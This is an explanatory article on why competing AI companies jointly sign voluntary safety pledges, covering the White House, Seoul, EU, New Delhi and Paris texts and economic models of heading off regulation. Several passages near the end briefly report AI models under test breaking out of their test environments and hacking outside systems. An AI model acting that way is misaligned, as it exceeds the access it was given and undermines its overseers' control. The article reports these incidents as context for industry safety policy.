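# Why competing AI companies sign the same voluntary commitments at the same time

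## The joint pledges and the question they raise

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence compete for customers, researchers and the specialised chips used to train their models. They also disagree publicly about how dangerous the technology is and how fast to develop it. Yet since 2023, groups of these companies have signed the same safety commitments, usually several on the same day, and each time a government or the European Commission has collected the signatures.

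In a recent American example, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at President Trump's meeting with technology executives on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the industry as "fractured over safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was its most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the strongest models, while OpenAI spent the same day presenting products meant to make AI more persistent and more independent of its users. Even so, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

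### Why joint signing is puzzling

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. A joint pledge is a single text of such promises that several competing companies, its signatories, sign together. The convener is the government, official or company that gathers the signatories and presents the text to them. Most of the promises concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time.

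At first sight, economists would not expect rivals to make such promises and keep them, because safety work looks like a collective action problem, in which all gain if all contribute but each gains more by leaving the contribution to the others. Suppose ten households share a private lane full of potholes, and every 100 euros spent on gravel gives each household 20 euros of benefit. If all ten pay 100 euros, each receives 200 euros of benefit and comes out 100 euros ahead. But if one household free-rides, meaning it benefits from the others' contributions without making its own, it still receives 180 euros of benefit and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a household is 80 euros better off not paying, because it gets back only 20 of the 100 euros it spends. If all ten reason this way, nobody repairs the lane.

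An extra month of safety testing presents a similar problem to the gravel. The company that tests pays the salaries, uses the computing time and launches later, but its competitors share the benefit, since an accident at one AI company can turn customers and legislators against all of them. The comparison is rough because testing also brings the company private gains, such as fewer lawsuits and a more reliable product, and some companies may care about safety for its own sake. Still, the incentive to let others go first is clear enough that joint signing needs an explanation. Either a signature contributes much less than it appears to, or something about signing changes that incentive.

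### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

The table sets out the main joint pledges in order of date.

| Pledge | Date | Companies | Content | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023, September 2023, July 2024 | 7, then 8 more, then Apple | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | Voluntary; no penalties or monitoring |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 at first, 20 later | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Voluntary |
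| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published July 2025; first signatories announced 1 August 2025 | About 26 at first; in September 2026, 21 in full and xAI in part | Chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act behind it binds all providers |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | 13 | Evidence on how people use AI; tests across languages and contexts | Voluntary |
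| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of control and audit | Voluntary; no enforcement mechanism announced |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | 10 | Shared evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Voluntary; governments signed too |

The Biden administration announced the first of these pledges, the White House commitments, on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

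*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight commitments in order. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find failures, using both their own staff and outsiders. They promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who obtains them can use to run it), and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-made content, to report publicly on what models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to large social problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

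The July commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company whose next model only equalled GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. When the eight further companies joined in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company well behind the leaders would then have to apply the promises to its next real improvement.

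The text also gave no guidance on the issue that most divided the companies, which was whether to release models openly. Meta had released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download and modify, while most of the others held theirs back, some of them citing the danger of misuse. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to release weights "only when intended", with no detail on how anyone should decide. Companies on both sides could therefore sign without changing their policy. The commitments also didn't specify how red-teaming results should affect a decision to launch.

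The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues observe that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. Companies in quite different businesses also signed identical wording, so some that largely did not develop models promised to protect model weights.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China as well as the United States. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

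Each signatory's central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework was to include thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each company committed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This is a much stronger commitment than anything in the 2023 text, although each company could set its own thresholds.

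The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of such models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risks.

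The code fits the same-day pattern least well. Providers sign by filling in a form and emailing it to the Commission, so the shared date is the date of the Commission's announcement. When the Commission published the names of the first signatories on 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies among them. By September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies. Four were large American technology groups (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM) and six were well-known model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs). The other eleven were Writer, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, Linagora, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

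**The New Delhi commitments of 2026.** India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a further joint pledge at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Thirteen developers took part, including global companies and Indian ones such as Sarvam and Soket. They committed to producing evidence about how people use AI, as a basis for policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluating models in more languages and local contexts. Neither commitment deals with the catastrophic risks at the centre of the Seoul text, and a company could honour both without holding back any product.

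**The White House accord of 2026.** The September accord returned to the control of dangerous models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the danger that a model breaks into computer systems.
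2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company repairs the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The wording on break-ins came soon after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new regulatory requirements but left room for later laws.

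**The Paris Call of 2026.** Less than six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France convened leaders, executives and researchers for another declaration. The version on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn. The list was still open. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), listed three more governments (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) but not Sakana AI.

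In the Paris text, developers commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Policymakers, researchers and developers agree to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Other passages are much softer. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The parties commit in general terms to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems, and they see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They acknowledge that it is worth exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, but do not promise one. The declaration contains no shared limit on acceptable risk, as *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc,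 2026) also notes.

The lists of signatories overlap heavily but are not identical. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU code, the September accord and the Paris Call. Google signed all but the Paris Call. Microsoft signed all but the accord, in which it was not one of the six companies taking part. Meta signed the Seoul commitments and both Washington texts, the White House commitments and the September accord, but not the EU code or the Paris Call. An explanation of joint signing therefore has to account for why the same few rivals keep signing together and why a company that signs one text does not always sign the others.

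### Why the EU code is a special case

Only one of the six pledges, the EU code, is backed by a statute. No law required companies to make the other five, and none sets a penalty for breaking them as such. A company that breaks one may be embarrassed, and a public promise can sometimes have legal consequences under other rules.

That statute is the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on every provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not it is a signatory. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Those with the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act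 from August 2* (2026).

A company deciding whether to sign is choosing how to prove that it complies. A signatory can point to its adherence to the code, while any other provider has to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. xAI uses both routes, since it can rely on the code for safety and security but must make its own case on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign and is still bound by every duty that applies to its models.

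The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused to sign, so "forcing" is an overstatement, but the choice is less free than it was in Seoul, where no statute applied to companies that stayed out.

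This makes the signatures on the code less puzzling than the others. In the lane example, the council would already have ordered all ten households to pay, then offered a simpler form to those that agreed to use its preferred contractor. A household that took the form would not be making a sacrifice for its neighbours. It also means that if a company publishes safety documents that both the code and the AI Act call for, an observer cannot tell from the documents alone whether the company is keeping a promise or obeying the law.

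### Three explanations

Researchers and critics have offered three main explanations for the pattern. Different explanations can apply to different companies that sign the same commitments, and to the same company at different times.

- **Heading off regulation:** companies sign in order to prevent, delay, soften or shape a law that they expect.
- **Cheap talk:** companies sign because a signature costs them nothing, binds nobody and leaves outsiders with no way to check it, so that careful and careless companies can sign alike.
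- **Real coordination:** each company would prefer to take more care if it were confident enough that its rivals would do the same, and signing together in public helps to give it that confidence.

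## How one text comes to be signed by many companies on one day

All three explanations are about motive. More immediately, the companies share a date and wording because a convener sets an occasion, somebody writes a single draft, and the companies that come decide whether to sign it. The 2026 accord is the easiest case to follow because reporters pieced together its history within two days.

### The accord of September 2026

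On 24 September 2026 President Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed Elon Musk, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman and Sundar Pichai among the expected guests, so the heads of several rival AI companies were due to be in the same room before anyone had proposed an accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the accord to their conversation.

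*Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) combines Gold's reporting for Semafor with Politico's and describes what happened next. Zuckerberg spoke to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump and circulated a draft before it. Huang helped gather support for the draft among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text, though it is unclear how much they changed.

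The meeting was a White House lunch on 29 September, five days after the dinner. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Bosses Head to White House as Safety Pressure Builds* (2026) shows that American media were naming guests by the evening before the lunch, although the White House had not yet confirmed the event. An executive who received the draft therefore had a deadline and a fair idea of who else would attend.

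More than a dozen chief executives attended. That afternoon, Trump and Johnson told reporters they were preparing to release an accord, and Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The page Trump posted that evening set no penalties. Trump had signed it alongside Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Pichai, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

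The signatories still disagreed when they agreed to sign. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account in which Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings just after the executives had agreed to sign. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. The executives then went outside and stood around Trump for the press. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what the same executives had said in public. Amodei and Altman had called for heavier regulation and a slowdown, while Huang wanted no new AI laws.

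People who disagree this much can sign the same page if it is general enough. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the accord's practices in place. On the most divisive point, the signers agreed only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei could take that as an opening for legislation, and Huang could sign it without accepting any particular law. Zuckerberg called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

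The order of events is well supported, but the division of authorship between Zuckerberg, Huang and the officials is less certain. Gold had one source for the origin of the idea and two more who confirmed it. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, and Meta declined to comment. Some of the five may also have been Gold's sources, and insiders can have reasons to exaggerate one man's part.

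If the account is right, several people shared the convener's work. The White House supplied the occasion and the guest list, Zuckerberg supplied the draft, and Huang did much of the persuading. The text would then have started as a draft from a company that was going to sign it, rather than as a list of government demands.

### Slower routes: Washington in 2023, Seoul and Brussels

In 2023 the White House did more of the work itself. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration did not invite Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to the headline of Fortune's *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited to its A.I.* (2023). Meta was still one of the first seven companies to sign the pledge eleven weeks later, and Zuckerberg would draft the accord three years after that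 meeting.

Accounts of who took the initiative differ in emphasis. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* described the July and September texts as agreements that the administration had "negotiated" with developers. The White House announcement, which Wang and colleagues quote, described commitments "which the companies have chosen to undertake immediately". A company can negotiate a text and then choose to accept it, but the announcement gives the companies more of the credit and leaves out the bargaining over the text.

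At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, South Korea agreed to co-host a follow-up, the Seoul summit, within about six months. After that timing was set, the British and South Korean governments prepared one text and took it to companies on three continents.

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. For those three, the central promise mostly described a document they already had. Most of the other thirteen original signatories had until the next summit, in Paris, to write one.

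The New Delhi commitments and the Paris Call also came out of meetings called by host governments. A summit helps get many companies to sign on the same day because the host wants something to announce, the leaders and executives are already travelling, and a company still hesitating that day will be missing from the published list. It can usually join later, as four companies did after Seoul, but it will get much less attention.

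The EU code came out of the longest and by far the most public process. The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage codes of practice. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, including model developers, copyright holders, academics and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts led the work as chairs and vice-chairs. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

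Despite the delay, the Act's duties for general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2025, which left providers 23 days to read the final code and decide whether to sign. OpenAI and Mistral AI announced their intentions within days of publication, followed by Anthropic on 21 July, Google on 30 July and xAI on 31 July. The Commission published its list on 1 August, one day before the duties began. To anyone who saw only that list, some 26 companies appeared to have acted together, but they had decided one by one over three weeks, facing the same deadline.

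These processes took from five days for the accord to more than nine months for the EU code. The accord had to be short and fairly general because busy executives had to accept it within days. Hundreds of people argued over the EU code for months, so it could include specific measures, which gave companies something definite to object to. Time was not the only reason for the difference, because the EU code was also backed by a statute, and lawyers on all sides read it with that in mind.

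### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Companies have also signed shared commitments under China's very different political system. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed a joint set of AI safety commitments. The convener was China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body closely tied to a research institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The companies promised, among other things, to organise safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more open about what their models can and cannot do.

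Much of this resembles the White House and Seoul texts. Those texts were already public, and Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul one seven months earlier. The drafters could therefore borrow from them, so the Chinese case is not an independent discovery of the same idea.

In the Chinese case, an organiser with standing in the industry, a common text and a published list of names were enough to produce a joint signing, without an American president or a Western legislature with a bill before it. The signatories' motives may still have differed from those of companies in the West. China had applied binding rules to public generative AI services since August 2023, so signatories could hope to influence later rules but not to prevent regulation altogether.

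Signing may also be less than fully voluntary here. A Chinese developer that turns down an alliance so close to its own ministry may reasonably worry about the next licence or inspection. American technology companies face a weaker form of the same pressure. The president was at the table in September 2026, and they depend on their government for export permissions and contracts, among other things.

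### Identical texts and different promises

Companies that signed the same joint pledge did not always promise the same thing. Wang and colleagues record, for example, that the July version of the 2023 White House commitments used "the current industry frontier" as the benchmark for a new model, while the September version used the signatory's own best model.

The change was stricter for companies behind the leaders, but not for everyone. Suppose the best released model scores 100 on a made-up capability scale. A leading company has an unreleased model that scores 120 and decides to release a smaller one that scores 110.

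The July version gave currently released models as its examples of the frontier. It would therefore cover the smaller model, because 110 is above 100. The September version compares a model with the best the company has *produced*. Read literally, it would not cover the smaller model, because the company has a better one in-house. The drafters may not have intended this, but a careful lawyer could rely on it.

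The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the first version covers every later model more powerful than GPT-4 and the others on its list, which would soon include a great many. If it refers to the time of each release, the first version covers only models more powerful than any before them. The first reading would mean much more work for a company that releases several models a year. It is also unclear whether the September wording replaced the earlier one for the seven companies that had signed in July.

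The EU code let companies differ more openly, because they could sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly damage innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The 2026 accord had no chapters, so a company with xAI's mixed opinion would have had to sign the whole page or not sign at all. Counting signatures across pledges is therefore misleading. Some companies that signed the shorter texts in full may have had reservations that they would have shown by signing only part of a text divided into chapters.

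The same text can commit companies to different things. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments set its own risk thresholds, so two companies could both keep the same promise while accepting quite different levels of danger.

### Companies that stayed out

Meta refused the EU code most explicitly. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that it would not sign. He argued that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

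The second argument is a coherent reason for a company to refuse. The Act applied to Meta whether or not it signed the code, so refusing allowed Meta to avoid only whatever the code added to the Act.

Meta's objection cannot by itself explain its decision, because Google shared much of it and signed. When Google announced its signature, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. He was also concerned about departures from EU copyright law and requirements that might expose trade secrets. The companies' public statements do not establish why they decided differently. Google may have put more value on a predictable relationship with the Commission, or Meta may have expected the extra measures to burden it more.

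Fourteen months later Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was circulating his own first draft of a safety accord. So Meta did not object to joint pledges in general, and its position depended on the content and on who was asking. The accord had no statute behind it and set no penalties. A company that writes the draft can leave out whatever it would refuse to sign, which is one reason to ask who wrote a pledge before reading much into its list of signatories.

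It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch, so the White House had not excluded them. A general dislike of joint pledges does not explain this either, since both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Microsoft went on to sign the Paris Call in November.

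Another possibility is that the accord was meant for a narrower group. Gold and Talcott described it as being with "AI frontier labs", and Microsoft and Amazon are better known in AI for renting out computing power than for their own models. But Nvidia signed even though it is better known for its chips than for its models.

Bezos may also have lacked the authority to commit Amazon that day, as he was no longer its chief executive. That would not explain why Nadella didn't sign for Microsoft, and a company that lacked only an authorized signatory could have signed later. When the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories in December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* listed the same six companies, with xAI under the name of its parent, SpaceX.

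It remains unclear why Microsoft and Amazon held back while their competitors agreed to sign. Both had a representative at a table with the president at the time. An invitation to the White House puts pressure on a company, but evidently not enough to guarantee that it signs.

### What a shared date can prove

When six rival companies sign a pledge on the same day, there is a common cause, as there was with the lunch and the start date in the AI Act. If six companies each picked one of the year's roughly 250 working days at random, with no contact or common deadline, each of the other five would have a 1 in 250 chance of matching the first company's date. The chance that all five would match it is about one in a trillion.

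A shared date and draft can lead companies to sign together whatever their motives. Suppose that, before the accord, an observer sees a 50% chance that the companies mainly want to head off regulation, a 30% chance that they are engaged in cheap talk and a 20% chance that they are really coordinating. (These figures are invented, and in practice the motives can mix.) Suppose also that, once the White House has scheduled a lunch and the guests have a draft, each explanation gives a 95% chance that the companies sign on the same day. Seeing them do so should then leave the observer's estimates unchanged.

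The observer learns that the companies signed on the same day. She multiplies each starting probability by 0.95, which gives 0.475, 0.285 and 0.19, and then divides each by their total, 0.95. The results are the 50%, 30% and 20% she started with. She learns nothing about motive, because signing on the same day was equally likely under every explanation.

Pledges on other subjects support the assumption behind this sum. In February 2026 the White House announced that technology executives would come on 4 March to sign promises to pay for the electricity their data centres use. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Summons Amazon, Google, Meta to Sign Power-Cost Pledge* (2026) reported that the promises would not be binding and that the companies invited included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The signing took place as planned, and Amazon said it was proud to take part, according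 to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Gather At White House To Pledge To Pay For Data Center Power* (2026).

A few months before that, many companies signed memorandums with the administration at the end of one meeting about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* listed direct competitors among the signatories, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia in chips, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in models. These companies did not need a shared view of AI safety to sign on the same day, whatever they wanted from electricity prices or federal science.

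The convener's role explains the date and much of the wording, but not why a company accepts. Cases in which companies decided differently are more useful for that. Google and Meta made different decisions about the same EU code, as did Nadella's and Zuckerberg's companies after the two men attended the same lunch. Since the companies in each pair had the same occasion and text, their different decisions must have another cause, such as what each expected to gain or lose by signing.

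## Signing to head off regulation

By signing, a company may help prevent, delay or weaken a law. Acting voluntarily with that aim is called regulatory anticipation, and the savings depend on which of the three happens. Suppose a law would cost the company 100 a year. If the pledge prevents the law, the company saves 100 every year. If the pledge only delays the law by two years, the company saves 200 in total, even though the law was always going to pass. If legislators copy the pledge's milder wording and the law costs 60 a year instead, the company saves 40 a year for as long as the law lasts.

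Companies also sign to prepare for a law that is certain. Signing doesn't change the law, but the company learns early what the regulator will want and may have an easier time when enforcement starts. Most of the signatures on the EU code are of this kind, because the EU had adopted the AI Act more than a year before anyone could sign, too late for a signature to prevent it. The American pledges are a better test of whether companies sign to head off a law, because Congress hadn't passed one when the companies signed.

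### Two models of pre-emption

Economists have modeled how firms use voluntary agreements to head off pollution rules. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), a working paper whose model appeared in a journal the following year, starts with one regulator and one firm. If the two fail to agree on a voluntary clean-up, the legislature may impose one.

The same reasoning applies to safety work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a law would require a company to do ten units of safety work at a cost of 10 each, or 100 in all. If the law has a 60% chance of passing, the company's expected cost is 60. If the company could do the work for 8 a unit by choosing its own methods, it should accept any agreement of up to 7.5 units, which would cost it at most 60. Without an agreement, the regulator can expect six units, which is 60% of ten. Any agreement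 between 6 and 7.5 units therefore leaves both better off.

If the law's chance of passing rises to 90%, the range rises to between 9 and 11.25 units. If the chance falls to 10%, the range is between 1 and 1.25 units, so the company can satisfy the regulator with very little. Segerson and Miceli found more generally that a likelier law usually means a more demanding agreement. They also found that some agreement benefiting both sides always exists when there is one firm, but that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several.

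The regulator gains from the bargain as well. The model in *On Coordination of Abatement* (de Vries, 2011) assumes that both sides can benefit from avoiding legislation. An official who convenes a joint pledge gets a result without a fight in the legislature, so the official may be heading off a law too.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can head off a law without negotiating. Citizens who want a law must first spend money and effort on organising and lobbying, and companies can discourage them by acting early. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a group of campaigners, and a successful campaign would cost them 30. If the companies do nothing, the campaigners would gain 20 overall, so they campaign. If the companies first take voluntary steps worth 21 to the campaigners, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would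 cost, so they don't campaign. The companies have then avoided the law by giving the campaigners less than half of what it would have achieved.

Maxwell and his co-authors also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases as membership grew. This evidence is indirect, since people in places with many conservationists may also press firms in other ways.

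Both models apply only if the threat of a law is credible, the voluntary measure costs firms less than the law would, and firms carry out the measure. It is much harder to check whether a company has kept a promise to test an AI model carefully than to measure a factory's emissions, and a legislator who realized that a promise was empty would have no reason to drop a bill.

### Six companies and one expected law

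When several companies face the same proposed law, each would prefer that the others act to head it off. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of passing and would cost each of six companies 100. Each company that signs a joint pledge lowers that chance by five percentage points and spends 15 on safety work. The table shows each company's expected total cost.

| Signatories | Chance of the law | Expected cost to a signatory | Expected cost to a non-signatory |
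|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 60 |
| 1 | 55% | 70 | 55 |
| 3 | 45% | 60 | 45 |
| 4 | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| 5 | 35% | 50 | 35 |
| 6 | 30% | 45 | – |

Signing alone costs a company 15 and reduces its expected legal costs by only 5, so no company signs alone. If all six sign, each company's expected legal costs fall by 30, leaving it 15 better off after paying for the pledge. But once five have signed, the sixth expects to pay a total of 35 if it stays out and 45 if it joins. Each company would therefore prefer that the others sign while it stays out, and if they all act on that preference, nobody signs.

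A participation threshold can solve this by making the pledge take effect only if enough companies sign. If all six must sign, a company that refuses can't benefit from the others' efforts. Its choice is between 60 with no pledge and 45 with one, so it signs. Each company's signature is decisive, and the pledge can work only if they sign together.

If the threshold were only four signatories, four companies might sign at a cost of 55 each, because the pledge would collapse if any of them left. The other two would pay 40 each without signing.

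*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) found this kind of partial participation in a fuller model. In its simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16, and threatens to tax both firms if they miss the target. Each firm would earn 64 under the tax, but 96 if both voluntarily cut two units. If only one takes part, it must cut all four units itself and earns 84, while the other still earns 100. The participating firm still cuts its emissions because it would earn 20 less under the tax.

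In that example, one firm always free-rides and the target is met anyway, so missing signatures don't prove that an attempt at pre-emption has failed. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the 2026 accord, would benefit just as much as the six signatories if it led Congress to delay regulation. Nothing in the public record shows that this was why they didn't sign.

None of the joint pledges is known to include a formal threshold, but a convener can create something similar. An accord signed only by Meta and Nvidia would have done little to convince Congress that the industry could regulate itself. If the executives at the September lunch thought that one prominent refusal would undermine the accord, each was in roughly the same position as a company under the all-six rule.

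The same six companies would also sign a pledge that changed little. Suppose it costs each company only 2, because they already do most of what it asks or because it asks very little. If signing still lowers a company's expected legal costs by 5, the company gains 3 whatever the others do, so all six sign without any threshold. The weak point is the assumption that a promise costing 2 influences legislators as much as one costing 15. It might, if legislators cannot tell the two apart or were already looking for a reason not to regulate.

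The sum also treats the companies as identical. A signature from OpenAI probably influences Congress more than one from a small developer. The law may cost some companies much less than others, and a company may even welcome a law that binds its rivals.

### When the audience is the public

A company may worry more about the public than about Congress. If the public strongly tends to judge a whole industry by the conduct of any one firm in it, a tendency called shared reputation, companies have a reason to make joint promises even when no law is expected.

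Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how far an accident at one American chemical company harmed others in the industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's trade association adopted a programme of safety and environmental promises called Responsible Care. Barnett and King found that the harm to other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after the programme began. Their results also suggest that an accident at a participating company did less damage to the rest of the industry than before.

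This is good evidence that a joint programme can protect a shared reputation. It doesn't show whether the plants became safer, because the programme's existence alone could have reassured investors.

AI companies had similar cause for worry in the months before the 2026 accord. Mascellino reports that three of the signatories had disclosed break-ins by models during testing, and that four of those break-ins involved Anthropic's Claude models. Basu called this the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

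The accord's wording on break-ins was a response to those incidents. Jensen Huang was also talking about reputation when he said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned." Nvidia had not disclosed any such incidents, but its sales depend on the companies that had, so it had good reason to care how the public saw them.

But the same events also made a law more likely. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warnings had prompted some lawmakers to act nearly three weeks before the accord. A company would have wanted to sign something that September whether it feared its customers or Congress. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if companies signed a joint pledge after a scandal in a year when no legislature was interested, or under threat of a law in a year without a scandal.

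### Which laws the signatories could expect

In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies stated that they meant to keep their pledges only until regulation covered the same issues, which made the pledges a stand-in for a law. This wording is consistent with an attempt to head off regulation, but it does not show that the companies wanted to do so, because a company that welcomed regulation could have agreed to the same sentence.

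Ee and O'Brien wrote at the time that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation. The commitments did not stop President Biden from issuing an executive order in October 2023, three months after the first signatures. The order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But Congress passed no general law on frontier models, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

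The Seoul commitments are harder to fit to the theory. They contained the strongest promise of any of the pledges, yet most of the companies that signed faced no bill at home that signing could obviously defeat. Some regulation was advancing, however. On 21 May 2024, the day the commitments were announced, EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval and the California Senate passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. The shared date was a coincidence, but companies had followed both proposals for months.

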